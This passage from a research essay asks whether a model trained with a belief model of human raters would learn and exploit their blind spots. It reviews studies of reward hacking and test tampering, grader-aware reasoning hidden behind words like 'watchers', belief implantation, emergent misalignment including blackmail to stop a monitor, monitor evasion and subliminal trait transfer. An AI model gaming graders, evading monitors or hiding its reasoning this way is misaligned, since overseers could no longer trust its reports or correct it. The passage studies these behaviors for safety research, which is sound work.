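Rarity would matter because training can reinforce only what the policy produces, as in the earlier example of a trick that appears in one answer in a million. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained avoided this limit by learning through small changes that each raised its reward. A bonus of either 0 or 1 makes such gradual learning harder because it gives no credit for partial progress.

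A description of the judge's biases would help most here. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked the same starting model to produce each feature, and it succeeded almost 99 percent of the time with blessings and 66 percent with the layout. The policy could therefore have earned both bonuses, but nothing in hundreds of training steps prompted it to try. One sentence describing the judge's biases could have done so, provided that the policy acted on it.

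When the policy did discover the layout bonus in the instruction task, exploitation spread slowly, probably because the layout was hard for the model to produce. The exploit's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Information about a blind spot can spare a policy the search for it, but the policy may still need practice to exploit it.

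These results come mainly from one small model, and each run had only one planted bias. A real judge has many biases, and a more capable policy might guess a rare one by reasoning about the judge. Still, the two failures are evidence that optimization doesn't find every flaw on its own. They therefore weaken the argument that a belief model is harmless because policies would learn its contents anyway.

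### Repairing the known flaws

If designers know where a grader goes wrong, they can try to fix it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* on a model trained to reply as a mental health counselor. The grader was a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. During training, the grader's scores kept rising, but the counselor model's results on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

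Another language model read samples of the replies and described 20 undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favor, such as stacking several questions together. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent. By the end of training, more than 90 percent of replies showed at least one of the patterns.

The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply showed none of these patterns and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained on it again earned rising scores, while its benchmark results again improved early and then fell. It exploited mostly different patterns from those in the first run.

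This suggests that a list of known flaws covers only those that the last policy happened to exploit. On ordinary test data, the retrained reward model chose the preferred reply 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.5 percent for the old one, so accuracy on that data did not indicate what would happen when a policy optimized for high scores.

But the experiment does not show that retraining must fail. A new reply counted as preferred only if it scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the comparisons may have removed the 20 known patterns while reinforcing biases nobody had identified. The language model that listed the patterns also received only 32 replies at a time, so it may have missed some of the "new" patterns earlier. Baldo and colleagues had more success adding penalties during training as patterns emerged. With the original reward model, this method ended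 at 3.80 on the benchmark instead of 3.37.

Knowing a grader's flaws becomes much less useful to a policy once designers repair them. But designers cannot assume that the flaws revealed by one policy's behavior will include those the next policy finds. Human blind spots are harder to repair than a reward model's, so knowledge of them may stay useful for longer.

### Habits and models of the grader

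The same researchers trained a model to write short stories, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A model can learn this habit without any theory of the grader, just as the robot hand could learn to hover without one.

A habit and a model of the grader can produce the same behavior during training. If a policy writes "galactic" out of habit, it will keep doing so after reading that its grader dislikes the word, but if it writes the word because it expects the grader to approve, it should stop. The coding policy's switch to the one remaining weakness does not show which kind of policy it was, because the switch took further training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests for the difference directly by changing only what a policy believes about its grader.

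Written reasoning offers less direct evidence. In the story experiment, the share of the policy's reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent. The mentions might reflect a guess about what that forum's readers like, or the name might be one more phrase that spread because it accompanied high scores.

Frontier models reason about evaluation more explicitly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined its reasoning model o3 during capabilities training, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. On one impossible coding task, for instance, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch how it had got around the requirements.

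Metagaming increased during this training, both on difficult engineering tasks and in alignment tests, many of which OpenAI had developed with the safety organization Apollo Research. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

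The model's ideas about the grader could be wrong. OpenAI's definition does not require them to be accurate, and in one scenario the model considered an increasingly wide range of possibilities about what the environment rewarded. Training seems to have taught the model to reason about what its evaluator would reward, but not to reach the right answer reliably. An accurate description of the evaluator would be especially useful to such a model.

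Critics object that the concept of metagaming depends on a boundary between doing a task and reasoning about its oversight, which the model cannot observe because it receives only a text and has to infer why somebody wrote it. An examiner may want students to think about how an exam will be marked, because doing so helps them work out what a good answer is. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt itself asks whether a piece of text is part of a process for overseeing the model, so the task requires reasoning about oversight.

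The objection is a good reason not to treat all metagaming as misbehavior, and OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself. The objection is weaker when a model decides whether to break a rule based on whether it expects a monitor to notice. It also matters less to the question of what policies learn, because a model that thinks about how an evaluator will grade its work is representing that evaluator, even if the evaluator doesn't want it to.

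Despite this reasoning, OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in the part of o3's training it studied. In many of the alignment tests, however, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high. Metagaming was uncommon in actual use. In recent samples, manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns.

### Knowledge that stays out of the reasoning

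Later safety training had mixed effects on o3. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of responses. In a scenario where doing well on a test would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent.

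OpenAI could not tell whether the apparent success in the log result meant the model had adopted better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing about the grader. It warns that directly penalizing reasoning about the grader could teach a model to avoid detection. Even without such a penalty, the reasoning can be hard to read. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this.

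A model's internal activity can reveal knowledge that its written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that both this model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about being graded at significant rates, though not always in words. During Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, internal activity indicated awareness of being graded in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading.

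Anthropic found that the newer model's awareness of graders increased during training and differed between coding environments. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), hidden awareness appeared in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, with 6 percent classed as exploitative. The figures for the two models may come from different selections of tasks, so they do not show a fivefold increase.

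Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects behavior by steering the network's internal activity away from it. The steering changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. According to Digital Applied, it affected hedging, reminders that the model had done as the user asked, and displays of transparency, but not the code itself. This fits a policy that has learned how to present its work to a judge. It doesn't prove that the network represents where the grader makes mistakes, because it could represent only the fact that it is being graded. Anthropic found less awareness of graders in deployment than in training, which suggests that models do not treat every user as a grader.

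## Does knowledge of the evaluator change what a model does?

Keeping a belief model away from a policy is worthwhile only if the policy would act on what it learned from the belief model. The most direct test is to give a model new information about its evaluator and see whether its behavior changes. Researchers have run several such experiments, mostly with automated graders, but what they taught the models varied widely.

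When a test suite scores programs, a model could learn what the grader prefers, such as double quotation marks over single ones. It could learn how AI systems behave, for example that they often cheat on these tests. Or it could learn where the grader makes mistakes, for example that a program passes if it quits before the tests run.

A model knows a grader's blind spots only if it knows where the grader errs, not just what it prefers. A grader that rewards double quotation marks detects them correctly, so a model satisfies it by using them. But a grader that counts an early exit as a pass gives credit for work the program did not do. In the notation used earlier for raters, a preference is part of R, and a blind spot is a difference between ε and λ.

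### Implanting a belief with documents

The simplest way to tell a model about its evaluator is to put the information in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

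A reward-seeking model represents its grader and chooses its behavior according to what it believes the grader rewards. Prompts are an unreliable way to measure this because models can be suspicious of what they read in them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes GPT-5.5 treating a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and siding with the user. In another example, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its behavior looked the same as that of a model that ignores graders.

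Synthetic document finetuning keeps the information out of the prompt. It trains a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true, until the model acts as if it believed the claim. Højmark and colleagues used it in four steps:

1. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which the claim is true. In one such world, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python.
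2. A language model broke the description into separate facts.
3. The same language model expanded the facts into thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
4. The researchers finetuned the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in ordinary pretraining.

The researchers generated about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens, from each description. They left out any account of how AI models respond to graders. If the documents had described models adopting a coding style to please a grader, the finetuned model might have imitated those models without caring about the grader itself.

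### Two copies with opposite beliefs

At first, the researchers implanted one preference at a time, which made the results impossible to interpret. They had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please OpenAI's leadership. When they then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that favored list comprehensions, it began to use comprehensions because it concluded that leadership would want to follow the regulation.

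The researchers call this belief transfer. It also affects experiments on graders, since a model whose only goal is to help users may reasonably infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Its style would then change in the same way as a reward-seeking model's.

To rule this out, the researchers put two authorities in conflict and trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers comprehensions and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of programs with feature f when the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers its opposite. The measure is

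R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the other authority. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out of the gap.

Differences in percentages can hide strong effects. If a model already uses double quotation marks 98 percent of the time, no belief can raise the figure by more than two points. The researchers therefore mostly compare log-odds:

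Δ_f = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)),

where p and q are the two rates in the gap. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts the same as one from 98 to about 98.7 percent, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

The experiments covered three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping immediately. None has a right answer, so a model has little reason of its own to choose either option. The authorities were the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control.

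### Checking the method on models with known targets

The researchers built three models that were each trained to please a known authority, because nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please. They put gpt-oss-120b in workspaces where the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted incompatible things, and told it to favor one of them. They kept the cases where it did, rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own goal, and finetuned a copy on the results.

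On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three models was trained to please. When the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the model trained to please the grader favored it by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method still worked for the models trained to please the grader and leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

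The researchers blame that model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the training to please users was the least successful of the three. Their explanation is plausible, and the training did move the model toward users. But the documents about the grader could also be more persuasive than the others, which would bias every measurement toward the grader. Comparing versions of one model is safer because the same bias should affect all of them.

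### How o3 changed during training

The main results are comparisons of this kind. The researchers tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of coding style, pair of authorities and direction. They then gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it had read about. The trend was clear on short Python problems, but on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17 percent probability that the grader's lead over users had grown.

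They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but can get the necessary access rights only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the log-odds gaps calculated from those rates.

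| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about its grader. Finetuning on documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty had a large effect. Documents that described it as rewarding task completion had little effect, because the checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87 percent rate before the finetuning. It may already have assumed that finishing the task earned reward.

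The same information could thus make this model behave much better or no better, depending on what it learned. A reward-seeking policy with access to a belief model might likewise cheat only where the belief model shows that raters won't notice. The experiment did not test this, since neither copy learned anything about what its grader could detect.

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late. Both tests resembled the situations in the documents, where some constraint interfered with a task. This resemblance probably made the implanted beliefs easier to recall.

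### Models that had learned to hack

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The synthetic documents mentioned none of these exploits.

Training on these tasks raised gpt-oss-120b's gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap was measured on the choice between comprehensions and loops in short Python problems and averaged over the three authorities that opposed the grader. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well, because OpenAI's leadership is less relevant to a model from another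 company.

A policy that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to write comprehensions for a grader that favors them. The large change in gpt-oss-120b is therefore evidence that reward hacking can teach a model to use information about graders more generally. The risk from a belief model then also depends on the policy's earlier training, because a policy that has already gained reward by exploiting one flawed evaluator may be more likely to act on a description of another.

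This tendency even interfered with the researchers' checks. When they asked the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b which coding style an authority preferred, about a quarter of its responses gave no usable answer. In these cases, it typically tried to look up the preference in a repository, website or hidden message that did not exist.

### How far to trust the measurements

Another possible explanation for the trend in o3 is that later checkpoints remembered the documents better while they worked. Among the longest responses on ten sets of alignment-related tasks, the share that mentioned the implanted facts rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the facts correctly, the grader's lead still grew. But this check uses little early data, because at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses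 on any of those ten sets qualified.

The models also rarely mentioned what users, leadership or EU law favored, and reasoned almost exclusively about the grader. The contrast was supposed to make them choose between two authorities, but they often seem to have considered only one. This weakens the claim that the models knowingly side with the grader against their developers. It matters less for the worry about belief models, because that worry requires only that the policy recalls information about an evaluator and acts differently as a result.

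Critics have pointed out that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, which might have made them give more weight to the developers' wishes if they had received it. Such training could well reduce the effect, but gpt-oss-120b was a finished model and favored the grader even before it learned to hack. The researchers stress that their evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short, simple programming tasks. They had to adjust the documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, so a finding of no effect in a new model would be hard to interpret.

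Future models might also recognize an implanted belief as false. The researchers used AI graders to scan about 80,000 responses for such suspicions and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They found only one clear case, in which a model wondered whether the grading rule was a red herring. The scan could not detect doubts that a model did not write down.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) raise a deeper problem with the technique. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a harmless way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke more favorably of hacking, even in debates and under adversarial prompts. Jose and Stastny hoped this belief would keep the model from becoming more generally misaligned when reinforcement learning later taught it to hack. It instead became more misaligned than models that had learned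 to hack without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

A model can therefore state an implanted belief that does not affect its later learning as its words would suggest. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing link between hacking and bad character. When they used documents to create a new link, between hacking and consequentialist ethics, the model did become more consequentialist after learning to hack.

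This criticism applies only partly to the o3 results. Højmark and colleagues measured what models did after the finetuning, with no further training, and a grader's preference about quotation marks is new information that conflicts with little the model had already learned. The belief that a grader values honesty may well have conflicted with o3's earlier training, yet it produced the largest change in behavior. It remains doubtful whether such beliefs would last through further reinforcement learning, as a policy's knowledge of its raters would have to.

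### Documents about how models behave

In January 2025, Anthropic published an earlier experiment that deliberately included what Højmark and colleagues left out. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set describes Claude as driven to maximize reward and often hacking, while the other describes it as following the user's intent and never hacking. The documents discuss hacking but contain no examples of it.

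The researchers finetuned pretrained models of several sizes on documents about either a hacking Claude or an honest Claude, then gave them tasks that invited cheating. One task asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a model counted as hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. In the largest model, the documents about a hacking Claude raised the rate of hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 percent. A model from Anthropic's Haiku line showed a similar pattern. The second-largest model in the size series did not hack more after finetuning on the documents about a hacking Claude, and the researchers did not know why.

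Some documents about the honest Claude argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. In the largest model, these documents raised the share of responses with reasoning about reward from 0.5 to 2.2 percent, while hacking fell. A model can therefore reason more about reward and still behave better if it believes that good behavior earns reward.

More serious cheating remained rare. After a short round of training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model trained on documents about Claude hacking tried to overwrite the tests grading its code in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model not trained on those documents. More realistic training as an assistant reduced this behavior to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except that one variant left a small rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1 to 1.5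 percent. Much weaker effects on hacking and political flattery sometimes remained.

Hu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and say they used an unusually large amount of text. The documents also gave the models a character to imitate, so the increase in hacking does not necessarily mean that the models used the information to earn reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about belief models, which describe raters rather than AI systems.

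A smaller follow-up is more relevant. The researchers took models trained on the documents and trained them further to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking. When the researchers then put them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking, all of them hacked more, but those trained on documents about Claude hacking showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others. The helpfulness training had hidden the documents' effect without removing it, and rewarding hacking made it reappear.

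### Documents about where the tests fail

Other experiments came closer to telling a model where oversight fails. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught Anthropic models ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending a program before the tests run. They taught some models through synthetic documents and others through hints in the prompt. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where these exploits worked.

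The models learned to hack, and their misbehavior spread beyond coding. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When training prompts described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but largely avoided this wider misbehavior.

The models had received both the knowledge and a reward for using it, so the outcome alone does not show how much each contributed. The knowledge seems to have mattered most for discovering the exploits. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get its models to discover them without documents or hints. This fits the earlier evidence that training cannot reinforce a trick the model never tries. But Redwood's models learned to tamper with tests through training that rewarded passing them, so models do not always need documents or hints.

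Knowledge of the exploits had much less effect without reward. When outside researchers repeated the experiment on openly available models, models given the documents hacked only very rarely before reinforcement learning if the prompt didn't remind them of the exploits. The same models without the documents never hacked. Reinforcement learning then made one family of models hack regularly but not another, although both had read about the exploits.

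Jose and Stastny also found that models learned to hack faster and more reliably after reading documents that described the exploits and presented hacking favorably. Their coding problems came with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by exiting early or by copying the expected answers into its program. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. By the end, the models that had learned to hack did so almost all the time, whether or not they had read the documents. Jose and Stastny attribute the faster start to both the information about the exploits and the favorable description of hacking, but their design can't show which mattered more. A list of the exploits without the praise would more closely match a belief model.

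Jose and Stastny also took models that had read the documents and trained them on a version of the tasks with the weaknesses repaired. These models were less misaligned than those that had learned to hack. The documents alone had caused some misalignment, mainly in a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, but rewarding the hacks made it considerably worse.

### From graders to human raters

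None of these experiments gave a policy an explicit model of human raters' errors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that Marks and colleagues (2025) implanted beliefs about what reward models prefer and found that a model then generalized to behave accordingly. This is closer to human judgment, since a reward model's odd preferences may partly reflect those of its raters.

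Knowledge of where human raters err would take more skill to use than a list of exploits. A model can end a program early with one line of code, and the trick works every time. To exploit a rater's weakness for tidy but false explanations, it has to write a new and convincing one for each task, and the rater may still notice. The model may also need practice, as with the layout bonus that one small policy was slow to exploit.

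Belief-aware training is meant to prevent this practice by withholding the reward for fooling raters. If the correction works, a policy that learned what the belief model contains would be in much the same position as the models trained on repaired tests, which had information about the exploits but got no reward for using them. If errors in the correction mean that some deception is still rewarded, the policy would be closer to the models in Hu and colleagues' follow-up, whose reward-seeking stayed hidden until an environment rewarded hacking.

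## Can a belief model be kept apart from the policy?

A belief model can help a policy exploit its raters only if the policy can access the information in it. Developers might therefore use the belief model to correct the reward and keep everything else about it from the policy. On this view, belief modeling is safe even if the policy would act on what it learned about its raters, because it learns nothing from the belief model.

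### One number between two networks

Lang and Forré's proposed procedure already suggests a way to keep the belief model apart from the policy. It uses the ratings only to fit a reward probe, a list of weights for how much each feature is worth, and then applies those weights to the features actually present.

Suppose the belief model and the reward probe sit in one network and the policy in another. The first network receives a record of what the policy did and sends back one number, the reward. The policy never receives the believed features, the weights or the ratings. The designers need the part that imitates raters only to fit the weights, so it doesn't have to run while the policy trains. They could delete it once the weights are fitted, unless they plan to collect more ratings later.

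A narrow channel can still be unsafe. A million rewards of eight bits each can carry up to eight million bits, enough to describe raters' habits. An exact correction keeps that information out of the reward, because the reward is then G(s) = ⟨λ(s), R⟩, which does not contain the rater's beliefs ε. In the two-camera example, hovering earns 0 in front of either camera. A policy that tried both cameras thousands of times would learn that hovering is worthless, but it would find no sign that one camera fools people.

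Giving the policy raw ratings would undo this. Raters give hovering 0.9 from the front and 0 from the side, so a policy that had both the rating and the corrected reward for an episode could subtract one from the other to get the overestimation error. The ratings alone would be almost as useful to a policy that already has a good idea of what it did and what people value. The policy could also receive the two signals at different stages of training. If developers train it on a corrected reward and later add a reward for users' thumbs-up, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the later stage rewards the hovering that the earlier one did not. A strict separation would have to cover every stage of training, and even then the policy would see the reactions of users who talk to it directly.

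### What an imperfect score teaches

A policy can learn where a scorer fails from the scores alone. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models alongside a monitor, an automatic detector of reward hacking that missed some kinds of hack. In one toy environment, a very small language model answered questions such as what color a banana is. It earned a bonus for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", and the monitor recognized all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalized the answers that the monitor flagged, the model settled on "indeed".

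A larger model, Qwen3-8B, did something similar with arithmetic puzzles. It had to combine given integers into an expression equal to a target, and it returned both a solution and the test for checking it. The monitor caught the model only when it replaced the test with one that always passes. When penalized, the model stopped doing this, but on about 26 percent of attempts it deleted the rule that each integer may be used only once. Larger and smaller penalties had much the same result. Anyone who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

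In belief-aware training, the network that supplies the true features λ is in the same position as the monitor. If it misses some kind of failed installation, the policy can learn to fail in that way. The policy would then be learning the network's blind spots rather than the raters'. But the two could be the same if the designers trained the network on human labels, because it may have learned to output what people would believe. The raters' blind spots would then reach the policy through the single number.

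### Shared base models, copied outputs and documents

A belief model and a policy can contain the same information even if they are separate networks on separate machines. In one version of Lang and Forré's proposal, the belief model is a foundation model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. If developers build the policy from the same foundation model, it has everything the belief model has except the one-sentence prompt. This follows from the design, but whether the policy would use that information is conjecture. The information might also be of little use, because Balog and Bakken found that such prompts imitate people's mistakes badly. Finetuning on real raters' errors should give a more accurate belief model, and it stores the new information in changed weights, which the policy lacks unless developers build it from the finetuned model.

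Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, would copy the information more directly. Developers could be tempted to do this because a belief model can produce convenient training data, such as simulated ratings or explanations of why people misread a log. Developers routinely use distillation to transfer skills, so it almost certainly could transfer this one, although none of the experiments discussed here tried it with a model of raters' beliefs.

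Text about raters could also end up in the training data, for example in annotation manuals or research papers about the belief model itself. The experiments with synthetic documents showed that text about graders can change what a model does, but they used thousands of documents written for that purpose. Whether a few stray documents would have a similar effect is uncertain.

An agent might also search for the belief model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) mentions a swarm of agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It attributes the break-in largely to misconfigured training environments, which the agents hacked to increase their reward. Keeping a belief model on another machine is therefore partly a matter of computer security.

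### Hidden transfer between related models

Developers can search training data for text about raters and remove it, but a model's outputs can carry information that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) described this effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) summarizes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and finetune a student model on the rest. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

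A fondness for cats is much simpler than a belief model, which maps what raters saw to what they concluded. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mapping can pass between models in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network that turns four integers into four others, so the task could not have appeared in the teacher's earlier training. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed all digits and any words connected with the task from its responses, then trained a student on what remained. They also tested two other traits.

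| What the teacher had learned | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arbitrary mapping (share of variance explained) | Almost no valid answers | 38% | 92% |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Cheating against a chess program (share of games) | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

A simple linear formula explains 27 percent of the variance in the mapping, so the student had learned somewhat more than a rough trend. It learned this only when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the teacher's text learned to answer with four integers, but the integers were no better than guessing the average. A student did learn letter counting from ordinary text, perhaps because it already had some of the skill.

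Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a conditional rule from a teacher model to its student. They taught the teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The student, trained on number sequences, did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. A rule about misleading raters would probably be conditional too, since misleading them works only when they can't check.

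In all these experiments, teacher and student came from the same base model. Researchers disagree about whether that is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction when Qwen and OLMo models were trained on each other's number lists. For example, after training on lists from an OLMo model that favored cats, Qwen chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, down from 2.0 percent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that both models must start from the same weights, because the student has to link the same oddities in the data to the same biases. The paper also cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

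But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that transfer between base models, which have not been trained as assistants, does not require the same initial weights or the same architecture.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they finetuned the whole network instead of using LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to a frozen network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A student with a hidden preference for wolves named them in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 percent without one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, finds that transfer does not require low-rank adapters such as LoRA.

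The evidence is good enough to justify some easy precautions. Developers can build the belief model and the policy from different model families, and they can avoid training the policy on the belief model's text or, especially, its token probabilities. Nobody has shown that training on these outputs can transfer a model of raters' beliefs to a policy.

Transfer through the reward alone is even more speculative, because the policy does not imitate the network that scores it. One reason not to rule it out is that models can pick up sycophancy from the overall pattern of preference data, even when no single comparison reveals it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect. A preference between two answers carries about as little information as a reward.

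### One-way gradients

A gradient is the set of small weight changes that would most improve a network's training score. If the reward probe reads the policy's own internal activity, the gradient can pass through the probe. Training can then raise the reward by changing what the policy does or by changing how the probe reads the same behavior. Treating the probe's reading as a fixed number at each training step blocks the second route, but the reading can still drift as the shared weights change. Using a separate, frozen network also prevents this drift.

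Fel and colleagues tried this kind of separation in an experiment on harmful answers. At the same level of usefulness, rewards based on a frozen copy of the initial policy led to less harmful behavior than rewards based on probes that the researchers kept updating. The trained policy was also easier to monitor.

Separate weights don't correct errors in the score. Ward and colleagues' monitors were simple programs that shared no weights with the policy, yet the policy learned to get around them.

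### Gradient routing

Sometimes developers can't keep the information out of the policy's network, because the policy learns both the information and the task from the same episodes. They may still be able to control where the network stores it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block the gradient selectively, so that chosen training examples update only chosen parts of the network, which developers can later delete.

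In one of their experiments, the policy can see where oversight fails. It moves around a grid of 25 squares, where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. Only some of the diamond and ghost squares are monitored. If the policy ends on an unmonitored one, the reward function gets no information about which it reached. Ordinary training penalized ending on a monitored ghost and rewarded every other finish. The policy learned to avoid monitored ghosts and to seek out nearby unmonitored ones.

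Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to train a policy with two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When the policy reached a monitored diamond, they updated only the diamond module, and when it reached a monitored ghost, they updated only the ghost module. They updated the whole network on unmonitored episodes. After training, they used only the diamond module to steer. With oversight on 5 percent of squares, this policy did about as well as policies trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

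The technique works with few labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a module is useful for the labeled examples, the network also uses it for similar unlabeled ones, so it is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. When they routed the word "California" to one position in a language model's internal activity, the model also came to represent "Oregon" and "Sacramento" there.

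Ward and colleagues applied the idea to the arithmetic puzzles. They added two sets of neurons to the network, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training updated only the neurons to be deleted. Otherwise, it updated both sets. The monitor did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. They also used separate programming problems, which offered no chance to hack, to train the neurons they would keep.

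Before the deletion, the model replaced the test on up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterward, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, including the kinds the monitor could not detect. On a version of the puzzles that cannot be hacked, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers deleted the same neurons without having routed anything to them, the model still hacked on about 22 percent of attempts.

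Developers could use the same method on a policy that reasons about what its raters will miss. Turner (2024) describes a similar aim in *Gradient Routing*, a talk about the method. A model trained to help with machine learning research may also learn to model human psychology, and Turner would like it to help "but maybe not be thinking so much about how to game us".

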